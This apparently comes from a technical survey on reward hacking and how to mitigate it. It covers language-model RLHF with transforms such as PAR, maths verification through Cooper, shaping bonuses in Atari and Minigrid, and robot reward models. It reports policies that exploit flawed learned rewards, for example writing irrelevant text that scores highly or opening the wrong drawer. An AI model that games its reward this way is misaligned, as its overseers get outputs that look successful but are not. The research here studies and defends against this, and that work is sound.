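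These runs were far too short to show the collapses that other researchers saw after hundreds of steps. Once a model gives the same answer to every problem, its errors are shared across problems, so averaging over a batch cannot remove them.

The two studies also had different results for fixed labels. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as current votes but produced much less of the correct update. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels did not reduce final accuracy. Fixed labels may therefore make learning somewhat slower but more stable, though no experiment has tested this directly.

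### Co-training with an outside check

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model during training, but with labels that the policy doesn't control. The reward model reads a maths problem, a reference answer and the policy's solution, and estimates the probability that the solution is correct. It is combined with Math-Verify, a rule-based checker of final answers. On a set of maths solutions, 96 percent of the solutions that Math-Verify accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63 percent of the correct ones, mainly because it couldn't parse unusual formats.

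In each training step, the reward model scores the policy's solutions, and GRPO uses the scores to update the policy. The reward model is then updated on a pair of solutions to the same problem. The first is a solution by the policy that the rule checker accepts. The second is a version that an assistant language model has rewritten to end in a wrong answer, which the checker must reject. The reward model learns to score the first above the second.

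Hong and colleagues compared this method with training on the rule checker alone and with training on a frozen copy of the reward model. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Rule checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Co-trained reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |

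(For Qwen, the paper prints averages of 54.9 without reinforcement learning and 38.9 with the frozen model, but the individual scores give the values shown here.)

With the frozen reward model, the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120, while the policy's accuracy on one benchmark began to fall from 58 percent. With co-training, the reward stayed around 0.5 and the policy's accuracy kept improving. The frozen model scored 89.4 percent on a test of reward models and the co-trained one stayed at about 89.7 percent throughout, so the test scores were almost no help in predicting this difference. The updates must have helped mainly on the policy's own solutions, which the test did not contain.

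Training collapsed here when the reward model was frozen, whereas Shafayat and colleagues stabilised training by freezing the labels. With stored labels, the policy earns reward only by giving the one labelled answer to each problem. A frozen reward model scores any text, including text unlike its training data, so the policy can find text that scores too highly.

Co-training beat the rule checker by only half a point on each model, so its main benefit was making a learned reward safe to train on. It also required reference answers and a checker whose approvals were nearly always right. For tasks without such a checker, like essay writing, a developer would need another source of labels that the policy cannot influence.

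## Learned bonus rewards for tasks with rare success

A reward given only for finishing a task, even if it is always accurate, is little help to an agent that never finishes. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders, jump over a skull and grab a key just to leave the first room, and an agent that starts with random moves almost never gets that far. For such tasks, developers often add a bonus for apparent progress. The agent still receives the true reward, but so rarely that errors in the bonus can determine what it learns.

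### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, the agent earned reward for getting closer to the goal and lost nothing for moving away from it. It learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer to the goal.

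An example from Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) shows how an agent can exploit a bonus. A bicycle moves along a row of positions towards a goal worth 100 points, and each move before that loses 1 point. A bonus of 3 points for every forward move makes a step forward worth 2 points, while a step back still loses 1. Going forward and back again therefore gains 1 point, and the agent can repeat this indefinitely. If every backward move loses 3 extra points, the round trip loses 2 points, as it did without a bonus.

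Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and let the bonus for moving from s to s′ be

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's actions cannot affect the state it starts in, so the bonus changes the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same. In an endless task with discounting, the first term shrinks to zero by itself. But if episodes can end in states with different potentials, the agent can increase its total bonus by choosing where to end, so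 the final potential has to be zero.

The result holds for any Φ, however wrong. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a faulty potential assigns 50 points to a ditch and 0 to the road next to it. Riding into the ditch earns 49.5 points. Each further step in the ditch loses 0.5 points, and over an endless stay the discounted losses add up to 49.5, which cancels the gain. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse. Without more knowledge of the environment, any other change to the reward may make a worse policy optimal, except multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant.

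A wrong potential can still waste a lot of training. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that for several algorithms, an agent with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as an agent without one whose initial estimates of future return include Φ. The faulty potential therefore acts like an initial estimate that the ditch is worth 50 points, which the agent has to correct by going there. The ideal potential is the best return attainable from each state, because it leaves the agent almost nothing to learn. In grid worlds where each step gave a reward of −1, Ng and colleagues used minus the estimated number of steps to the goal as the potential, and learning became much faster.

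The theorem applies to whatever reward the developer adds the bonus to. If that reward is a learned model with errors, potential-based shaping preserves its flawed optimum. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) notes that computing an optimal policy is the main use of a learned reward, and that potential shaping always preserves the set of optimal policies. Using the learned score as the potential doesn't help if there is no other reward, because every policy would then have the same return, −Φ(s₀).

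### What similarity scores pay for

Many learned bonuses don't have the potential-based form. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied agents that follow an expert's walkthrough, a list of instructions such as "climb down the middle ladder". The bonus comes from a vision-language model trained to match images with text. It equals the cosine of the angle between the model's vectors for the agent's recent camera frames and for the current instruction, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The agent collects this bonus at every step until its total for that instruction reaches 2, then moves on to the next instruction.

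Huang and colleagues describe two weaknesses of this measure. First, it responds more to shared words and appearances than to what has changed in the world. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" lead to very different states, but their vectors may be close together. Second, it is insensitive to the structure of a task. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may get a high score just for picking up the tool. If the instruction is to turn off the machinery before maintenance, doing the maintenance first may score about as well as following the instruction.

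To test this, the researchers corrupted matching pairs of trajectories and instructions by reversing the frames, putting "do not" in front of the instruction, swapping the order of two subtasks or cutting off one half. The corrupted pairs still got high scores, although the researchers had used similar pairs as counterexamples when fine-tuning the models. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents in training received rewards throughout the game's map, including for falling off cliffs.

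A reward model can look accurate on a test set and still give most of its rewards to failures during training, because failures are so common there. Suppose a model rewards 97 percent of successes and 1 percent of failures. On a test set with equal numbers of each, 99 percent of its rewards go to successes. If an untrained agent completes the instruction in only one of every 1,000 attempts, that share falls to 9 percent. These figures are made up, and they assume that the agent hasn't yet learned to exploit the model's errors.

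### Similarity bonuses against exploration bonuses

Huang and colleagues trained PPO agents in Montezuma's Revenge, in a Minigrid task where the agent visits objects in a given order across several rooms, and in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. They compared two similarity bonuses. Pixl2R scores only the latest frame, while ELLM- scores a stretch of the trajectory. Their baseline was DEIR, an exploration bonus that rewards new observations without using any instruction. Their performance score combines the success rates on all subtasks, so one lucky episode has little effect on it.

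Averaged over the three environments, agents with Pixl2R scored 49 percent below those with DEIR, and agents with ELLM- scored 41 percent below. Pixl2R's deficit varied widely, from 18 percent in Montezuma's Revenge to 52 percent in Crafter and 78 percent in Minigrid. Agents with either similarity bonus also scored lower than agents with no bonus in every environment, though the difference for ELLM- in Montezuma's Revenge was very small (0.150 against 0.151).

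Adding DEIR to a similarity bonus did not undo the harm the bonus caused. In Minigrid, agents scored 55.5 with DEIR alone, but 17.3 with both DEIR and the similarity bonus Pixl2R.

The Crafter results are weaker evidence against similarity scores than the other two. Huang and colleagues found that the walkthrough itself held agents back there, because it was a fixed list of steps towards mining a diamond and did not cover events such as a zombie attack. Even a reward model that detected perfectly whether agents followed the walkthrough would have rewarded a poor plan. The reward models for Crafter had a precision of 98 percent on test data, meaning 2 percent of their positive classifications were wrong, but the agents' poor performance doesn't show that these errors were to blame.

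### Why overestimates mislead more than underestimates

Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, which Ching-An Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2021, offers one explanation of the harm. A heuristic h(s) estimates the best return attainable from state s. The agent trains on a modified task with reward

r + (1 − w)γh(s′)

and a discount factor of wγ instead of γ, where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. With w = 1, this is the original task. A smaller w makes the agent look less far ahead and rely more on the heuristic, which speeds up learning if the heuristic is good. The lower discount factor also means that the guarantee for potential-based bonuses no longer applies, unless the developer gradually raises w to 1 during training.

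Suppose γ is 0.9, w is 0.5, and the agent is four moves from a goal that gives a reward of 1. With an exact heuristic, the route to the goal is worth 0.73 in the modified task. If the heuristic is wrongly zero everywhere, the route is worth 0.45³, or about 0.09, and everything else is worth 0. The best policy is unchanged, but the heuristic doesn't help the agent find it. Suppose instead that the heuristic is exact along the route but assigns 1 to a dead end one move away. Staying in the dead end earns 0.45 per move, for a discounted total of 0.45/(1 − 0.45) = 0.82. This is more than 0.73, so the best policy in the modified task never reaches the goal.

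Huang and colleagues make the argument with an upper limit on the loss that the heuristic causes. The limit is proportional to the sum of two terms:

- The first adds up how far h falls short of the true value along the path of the best policy.
- The second adds up how far h exceeds the best value attainable in the modified task, along the path of the agent's own policy.

A heuristic is pessimistic if, in every state, some action's immediate reward plus the discounted score of the next state is at least as high as the current state's score. The second term is then never positive. Overrating a single state is enough to break this condition, and because the agent chooses its own path, it can return to overrated states and make the term larger. An underestimate contributes only along the best policy's path, which the agent's choices don't affect.

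The argument compares upper limits, which may not reflect actual losses. Underestimates still increase the first term, and they can lead the agent to a worse route if the reward model recognises successes there but misses them on the best one.

### Experiments with deliberate errors

Huang and colleagues tested the effects of false negatives and false positives with simulated reward models that read the agent's position from the game. In one comparison, the false negative model withheld the reward at x percent of the subgoals. The false positive model rewarded every subgoal, but also gave a one-off reward of 0.1 at locations covering x percent of the map. False positives lowered final scores more than false negatives did.

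The same x produces different amounts of error in the two versions, though. On a map with 1,000 locations and 10 subgoals worth 1 point each, an x of 10 removes one point of correct reward in the first version and adds 100 false rewards, worth 10 points in total, in the second. The experiment therefore shows that many small false rewards can do more harm than a few missing correct ones, but it doesn't show that a false positive is worse than a false negative of equal size.

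Another experiment used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, where the goal was to reach an exit. It combined simulated bonuses with RND, which also rewards new observations. The area under the reward curve measures how quickly agents learned.

| Training reward, in addition to the game's own | Area under reward curve | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | all runs failed | 0% |
| RND | 0.550 | 100% |
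| Perfect instruction bonus | 0.287 | 100% |
| RND and perfect bonus | 0.608 | 100% |
| RND and bonus that also pays near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| RND and bonus that pays for instructions in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Huang and colleagues treat the run with RND alone as the extreme case of false negatives, since it gives no reward for following instructions. The agent did only slightly worse in this run than with RND and a perfect bonus, and the difference was within the reported spread of the results. False positives made RND agents much slower than with no instruction bonus. Some of the bonus near each target went to agents falling off a nearby cliff.

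The bonus that ignored the order of the instructions was the most harmful. Agents kept pursuing the reward for the last instruction, to walk left to the door, without first fetching the key that opens it. Completing every instruction would still have earned the highest total reward, so the best policy had not changed. A bonus can therefore preserve the best policy and still prevent the agent from learning it, if another source of reward is easier to reach.

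Agents learned more slowly with the perfect bonus alone than with RND alone, even though the bonus contained no errors, because the expert's instructions led them down a ladder and along a conveyor belt. The RND agents found a shortcut by jumping directly to a rope.

For automatic checkers, too, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that even very frequent false negatives may only delay training.

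### Building the BiMI reward

To reduce false positives, Huang and colleagues replace the similarity bonus with one they call BiMI, for "binary mutual information". It makes three changes.

The method first turns the similarity score into a yes-or-no signal. The researchers score a calibration set of trajectories that fulfil their instructions, and choose a threshold q̂ that at least 90 percent of these scores reach. Scores below q̂ earn no reward, so an agent can no longer accumulate reward from mediocre similarity scores.

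The agent then receives the bonus only once per instruction, as soon as the score reaches the threshold, and moves on to the next instruction. A false positive could add up to 2 points per instruction in each episode under the old rule, but adds at most 1 under the new one. However, a single false positive also makes the agent skip the rest of its guidance for that instruction.

The last change reduces the payment for signals that fire often. Let p(l) be the share of time steps at which the signal for instruction l fired in the previous round of training. The complete reward is

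max(1[score ≥ q̂] − p(l), 0),

where the bracket equals 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. If the signal for "climb the ladder" fires at 60 percent of all steps, whatever the agent is doing, a new firing pays only 0.4. If it fires at 1 percent of steps, it pays 0.99. The subtraction comes from mutual information, with the logarithm replaced by the linear form that Li and colleagues proposed.

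Frequency is only a rough sign of error, however. For a given instruction, the subtraction lowers the rewards for real and false successes by the same amount. It also barely reduces the reward for a false positive that the agent needs to trigger only once per episode. Giving each reward only once stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but the total still depends on how many instructions the agent appears to complete. BiMI is therefore not potential-based, and the theorem of Ng and colleagues does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

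### What the threshold guarantees

The threshold limits how many real successes the reward model misses, but it doesn't limit false positives, because the calibration set contains no failures. Suppose the scores of successful trajectories are normally distributed with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.03. A threshold of 0.262 accepts 90 percent of them, and the calibration procedure would choose it regardless of how failures are scored. If the scores of failures are also normally distributed with the same standard deviation, 2 percent of failures reach the threshold when their mean score is 0.20, and 73 percent do when it is 0.28.

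Huang and colleagues' test data show such differences. On Crafter, the fine-tuned version of ELLM- recognised 97 percent of successes, and 98 percent of its positive judgements were correct. On Minigrid, it recognised 98 percent of successes, but only 73 percent of its positive judgements were correct. A version based on a video model, which the researchers did not use for training, recognised 97 percent of successes on Minigrid, but only 17 percent of its positive judgements were correct. Even the guarantee for successes applies only to trajectories like those in the calibration set, which came from experts, not from an agent in training.

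(The published pseudocode takes the 90th percentile of the successful scores as the threshold, which would reject about 90 percent of successes. The guarantee requires the 10th percentile. Since the test data show that the models recognised at least 94 percent of successes, the experiments probably used a low threshold.)

Measuring the false positive rate requires scoring labelled failures as well. *VLAW* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to judge robot trajectories, did this with 40 hand-labelled trajectories. Asking the model for a yes or no produced too many false positives, so *VLAW* accepted a trajectory as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced false positives on the labelled set.

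### How well BiMI works

The table shows the average scores of agents in Huang and colleagues' experiments. "Threshold only" means the one-time payment without the subtraction for frequency.

| Bonus | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, threshold only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
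| Pixl2R, BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI, with DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM-, threshold only | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| ELLM-, BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM-, BiMI, with DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

BiMI helped most in Minigrid, where the reward models were less precise than in the other two environments. It tripled the score of agents with Pixl2R and raised that of agents with ELLM- by 74 percent. Most of the gain came from the threshold and the one-time reward.

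In Montezuma's Revenge, BiMI improved the scores by only 14 percent and 4 percent. Huang and colleagues attribute this to how rarely BiMI gives rewards, which leaves the agent without any for long stretches. DEIR provides rewards during these stretches, and the combination scored 53 to 60 percent higher than DEIR alone. Without BiMI, combining DEIR with a similarity bonus only about matched DEIR alone. The success rate for grabbing the key in the first room, one of the hardest subtasks, also rose.

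BiMI lowered the scores in Crafter by 15 percent for Pixl2R and 12 percent for ELLM-, although the threshold alone had raised them slightly. A Crafter agent has to drink water repeatedly to survive, so the signal for drinking fires often when the agent is acting correctly, and the subtraction then reduces its reward.

Huang and colleagues report that adding BiMI improved performance by an average of 67 percent for Pixl2R and 22 percent for ELLM-, but BiMI alone did not match DEIR in any of the three environments. BiMI combined with DEIR was clearly better than DEIR alone in Montezuma's Revenge, about equal in Minigrid and much worse in Crafter, where it also did worse than no bonus. BiMI therefore made a harmful bonus much less harmful, but using the instructions clearly improved on DEIR alone in only one of the three environments.

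The experiments were too short to show whether agents with the original bonus would eventually have recovered. They ran for 1 million frames in Minigrid and Crafter and 8 million in Montezuma's Revenge, a game that takes about a billion frames to master.

### Searching for false positives before training

BiMI reduces how much an agent gains from reward errors without locating them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) had earlier proposed a method, ReQueST, that looks for these errors before the agent is deployed. ReQueST first learns a model of the environment from random exploration. It then uses this model to construct imaginary trajectories, has a person label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and retrains the reward model on the labels.

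One group of imaginary trajectories maximises the predicted reward. If the person labels one of these as bad, it is a false positive that the method can correct. Other groups minimise the predicted reward, maximise disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, or differ as much as possible from earlier examples.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in the lower left corner of a square without entering a trap in the upper right. While training data was being collected, the agent started near the goal and rarely saw the trap, but in the test it started in the upper right corner. Reward models trained only on real trajectories wrongly extrapolated high rewards for moving up and right, past the goal, and their agents ended up in the trap in 75 percent of tests. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. This is an example of what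 Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, because the agent gets information about a state without having to visit it.

The labels came from a program that knew the true reward, so the experiments don't show how well people would judge such trajectories. Imaginary trajectories can also become too strange to label. In the navigation task, the method had to be able to propose states the agent could not have reached from its start, but in a car racing game it worked best when every trajectory was physically possible.

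*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to vision-language rewards. It first shows the problem on a simulated robot that has to assemble a nut. When the robot trained only on a vision-language model's yes-or-no judgements, the reward rose but the robot never succeeded. Typically, the model signalled success while the robot was still picking up the object.

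Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction given to the vision-language model before training starts. It needs three to ten demonstrations by an expert. Cutting each demonstration off after every time step gives many clips, nearly all of them unfinished. A second model proposes a new wording, and the method keeps it if it improves

(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted).

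This puts almost all the weight on false positives, whereas BiMI's threshold controls only missed successes. As a result, the search can prefer a useless wording. One that makes the model always answer "no" scores 1.00, just below the 1.01 of a perfect wording but above the 0.99 of a wording that recognises every success and accepts 2 percent of unfinished clips. The researchers therefore repeat the search several times, from different starting points and with different models, and keep the best result. They report that robots learned better with the rewritten instructions than with other vision-language rewards, both in several simulated tasks and on a real robot that puts a lid on a pot.

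All the negative examples in this method come from the early part of successful demonstrations. They train the reward model to withhold reward until the task is finished, but none shows the robot finishing the wrong task.

### When success and wrong behaviour rise together

Reward models built for robots make such mistakes too. *RoboReward* (2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed to estimate a robot's progress, and found that it overrated some failures. The model also gave only 2 points out of 5 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open as instructed.

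A developer who checks the true success rate may still miss these errors. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using only scores from Robometer, a recent robot reward model, as the reward. They compared this with training on the simulator's exact measure of task completion. The starting policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2 percent of attempts. In 14.1 percent, it failed and opened the upper drawer further instead.

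| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Exact completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Re-rendered Robometer | +14.1 points | +1.9 points |

On a physical robot, success rose after training with either Robometer or exact completion as the reward. Wrong-drawer failures also rose, from 8.3 to 24.2 percent with Robometer but only to 10.0 percent with exact completion.

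On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer scored a random success higher than a random failure 85 percent of the time. For wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 54 percent, little better than guessing. Robometer looked accurate overall because these made up only about a sixth of all failures, and most of the others got low scores.

The rule for training with a KL penalty explains why both outcomes become more common. It multiplies each outcome's share of attempts by e^(score/penalty weight), then rescales the shares to sum to 100 percent. Suppose 17 percent of attempts succeed and score 0.6, 14 percent open the wrong drawer and score 0.55, and 69 percent fail in other ways and score 0.2. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the shares become 46, 29 and 25 percent. Wrong-drawer attempts about double, even though successes score higher, because both outcomes replace low-scoring failures.

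The important comparison is therefore between an outcome's score and the score of the behaviour it would replace. Luo and colleagues used this comparison before training to predict which of three arrangements in a cube-stacking task Robometer training would exploit. The starting policy chose the cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube replaced stacking the right one. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent in the predicted arrangement and did not increase in the other two.

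Luo and colleagues used the same reasoning for the repair in the last row of the table. They re-rendered each attempt with every object the instruction didn't name back in its starting position, and had Robometer score the new frames. Opening the upper drawer then doesn't show in the images and earns no reward. The repair needs no labels, but it needs a way to re-render the scene and removes only errors caused by moving the wrong object.

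## Bounding and rescaling reward-model scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model is usually trained on a preference model's score, which can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving. Developers can respond without retraining the preference model, by passing its score through a function before the language model trains on it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several such functions in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They concluded that the training reward should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off.

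### A sigmoid of the score difference

Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares the score r of the policy's answer with the score r_ref of a reference answer, which the starting model wrote to the same prompt. The training reward is

σ(r − r_ref).

The table shows this reward next to its logarithm, which an earlier method uses.

| Score minus reference score | PAR | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
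| −5 | 0.007 | −5.01 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| 5 | 0.993 | −0.007 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | −0.00005 |

Raising a response's score from 0 to 2 points above the reference adds 0.38 to PAR's reward, while raising it from 5 to 10 points above adds less than 0.007. The policy starts as a copy of the model that wrote the reference answers, so its score differences begin near zero, where the reward curve is steepest.

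Under the Bradley-Terry formula, σ(r − r_ref) is also the reward model's predicted probability that a judge prefers the policy's answer to the reference answer. Subtracting the reference score removes the arbitrary zero point of the scores. Without this step, a prompt whose answers all score around 8 would start the policy on the flat part of the sigmoid. A plain sigmoid of the score did much worse in the experiments. PAR averages the probability over ten reference answers by default, but using one worked about as well.

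Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, had derived the log-sigmoid from a definition of what training should achieve. They call an answer good if a judge would prefer it to a reference, and they want the policy to write as the starting model would if it wrote only good answers. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying each answer's starting probability by p, the probability that the answer is good. Training with a KL penalty of weight 1 multiplies the starting probability by e^reward, so the reward must be log p. They set the reference score at the 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's answers.

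Suppose one answer beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. Training on the raw score multiplies the second answer's likelihood relative to the first by ten, although a reward model can barely distinguish such answers. With the log-sigmoid transformation, the factor is only 1.01.

The logarithm also helps to combine several rewards, because adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. An answer with a 0.9 chance of being good on each of helpfulness and harmlessness has the same total raw score as one with chances of 0.45 and 0.99. The log-sigmoid total favours the balanced answer, whose product of probabilities is 1.8 times as large.

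PAR uses the preference probability as the reward, while the log-sigmoid reward is the logarithm of that probability. Li and colleagues examined the same choice for classifier rewards. The difference matters mainly for poor answers. Raising an answer from 5 points below the reference to 4 points below adds 0.01 to PAR's reward but almost 1 point to the log-sigmoid reward, which has no lower limit.

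### Why a bounded reward steadies the critic

PPO trains its critic by minimising the squared error of its return predictions. When returns vary widely, a few answers with extreme returns dominate this loss. Fu and colleagues found that the critic's loss was much less stable with the raw score than with PAR.

The critic's errors reach the policy because PPO usually mixes the reward that an answer received with the critic's predictions at later tokens. The parameter λ, which was 0.95 in these experiments, sets the mixture. For a token 50 places before the end of an answer, the final reward has a weight of about 0.95⁵⁰, or 8 percent, in the advantage. The critic's predictions make up the rest, so a critic that can't fit its targets distorts most of the update.

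The paper proves that if every per-token reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². With the experiments' discount factor of 0.999, this limit is a million, which is too high to be useful. But PAR gives its reward only once, at the last token, and that reward is between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 1/4, apart from some variance added to the return by the KL penalty. The raw score's variance has no such limit.

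### Results after one pass through the data

Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. They kept about 33,000 training examples and trained a reward model that ranked about 70 percent of test pairs correctly. They then used PPO to train the policy for one pass through the prompts with each kind of reward. They saved ten checkpoints per run and had DeepSeek-V3 compare the checkpoints' answers to 256 test prompts with the starting model's answers. They presented every pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the answer shown first.

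The next table gives results for the last checkpoint on two public benchmarks. The AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate is how often the judge preferred the policy's answer to the starting model's, corrected for answer length. MT-Bench scores conversations from 0 to 10.

| Training reward | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
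| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Clipped score | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Standardised score | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Min-max rescaling | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |
| Weight-averaged reward models | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Reward model with length separated out | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Regularised reward model | 0.0% | 1,868 | 1.45 |

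When the raw score was used as the reward, the proxy reward kept rising while the win rate fell. One policy, asked to prepare slides on chip design for aerospace, wrote about cosmic threads and celestial gardens.

Standardising subtracts the running mean of the scores and divides by their running standard deviation. Clipping limits scores to within one standard deviation of the running mean. Clipping failed even though it bounds the reward at any moment, probably because its limits move with the policy. If the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, the reward can't exceed 5, but if the policy raises its mean score to 8 and the standard deviation stays the same, the limit becomes 10. Setting a constant ceiling on the score did reduce reward hacking, as did raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1.

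Min-max rescaling maps the lowest score so far to 0 and the highest to 1, which bounds the reward without levelling off. Over one pass it came within four points of PAR, so the bound seems to matter more than the exact shape over that length of training. The shape mattered more during a second pass, when win rates declined with min-max rescaling and with weight-averaged reward models but stayed high with PAR.

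A reward curve that levels off can still allow reward hacking. Fu and colleagues tried a steeper sigmoid shifted to the right, σ(3(x − 3)), where x is the score difference. Its slope at x = 0 is about 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for PAR, and its steepest point is at x = 3. The policy learned slowly at first and hacked the reward later.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has little effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint, so the gap between 0.1 and 70.8 percent overstates how much PAR improves the best attainable policy. PAR's main benefit is that good performance lasts longer, which makes the timing of early stopping less critical.

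The comparison also used the same small KL weight, 0.005, for every reward. Min-max rescaling and PAR shrink the reward relative to the penalty, much as a larger weight would, so a better-tuned penalty might have kept some of the other runs from failing. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues made a fairer comparison in this respect by training policies at several KL weights for each reward. The log-sigmoid gave better win rates than the raw score at a similar KL divergence.

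### Other models and algorithms

Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison between PAR and the raw score on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with four models and GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under PPO, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B hacked the raw score and then collapsed, with the proxy reward and the win rate both falling. PAR prevented the collapse in both models. Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily with either reward.

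The collapses differ from reward hacking, because a policy that exploits its reward model does not lose proxy reward. They look more like failures of the critic. Gemma2-2B showed both problems in turn when trained on the raw score with A2C, a simpler algorithm that also uses a critic. The proxy reward first rose from 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell. The proxy reward then dropped to 1.7, and the win rate ended at 0.40. With PAR, the win rate stayed near 0.74.

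PAR made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from 0.68 to 0.52 with the raw score and to 0.62 with PAR, while DPO, which uses no reward model, reached 0.74. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw score did slightly better than PAR (0.84 against 0.81). Fu and colleagues say these results support their view that much of PAR's benefit comes from a steadier critic.

Another possible explanation is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can restore the small difference left by PAR's sigmoid. For example, a group of five answers might contain one ordinary answer with a score difference of 0, three good ones at 5 and an exploit at 10. On the raw score, the exploit has an advantage of 1.58 and the good answers have 0. With PAR, the exploit has 0.53 and the good answers 0.49, so training barely favours the exploit over the good answers. But if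 a fourth good answer replaces the ordinary one, the exploit's advantage is 2.0 and the good answers' is −0.5, with either PAR or the raw score.

Two of the paper's authors also judged 200 answers from the PAR runs by hand. One preferred the policy's answer in 70.0 percent of cases and the other in 71.5 percent, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5 percent. This supports using GPT-5-nano as the judge, although the sample contained no answers from runs on the raw score.

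### A false optimum survives an increasing transform

PAR never reverses the order of two answers to the same prompt, as long as both are compared with the same reference. If the reward model gives its highest score to a bad answer, that answer still has the highest reward after the transform. The transform therefore doesn't change which answer best-of-n selection picks, but it does change how strongly training pushes the policy towards the bad answer.

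A made-up prompt shows how large this effect can be. The starting policy gives an ordinary answer 95 percent of the time, a good one 5 percent of the time and an exploit once in a million tries. These score 0, 5 and 10 points above the reference, respectively. The table shows the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β.

| Reward | Ordinary | Good | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, β = 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
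| Raw score, β = 1 | 11.3% | 88.4% | 0.26% |
| PAR, β = 0.1 | 12.0% | 88.0% | 0.002% |
| PAR, β = 0.0005 | 0% | 8% | 92% |

At β = 0.1, a policy trained on the raw score always produces the exploit, while one trained with PAR almost never does. Making the penalty ten times larger also makes the exploit rare under the raw score, but still more than a hundred times as common as under PAR at β = 0.1. If the penalty is weak enough, the exploit dominates under PAR too.

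Bounding preserves the order of answers but can change the order of policies, which depends on average reward. A policy that always scores 2 points above the reference averages 2, while one that alternates between 10 points above and 2 below averages 4. Under PAR, the steady policy has the higher average, 0.88 against 0.56. A bounded reward therefore discourages policies that make up for many poor answers with a few extreme scores. It also prevents the construction behind catastrophic Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues' policy gains 10 points on average from answers that it gives 0.01 percent of the time, but if the reward lies between 0 and 1, these answers can add at most 0.0001 to the average.

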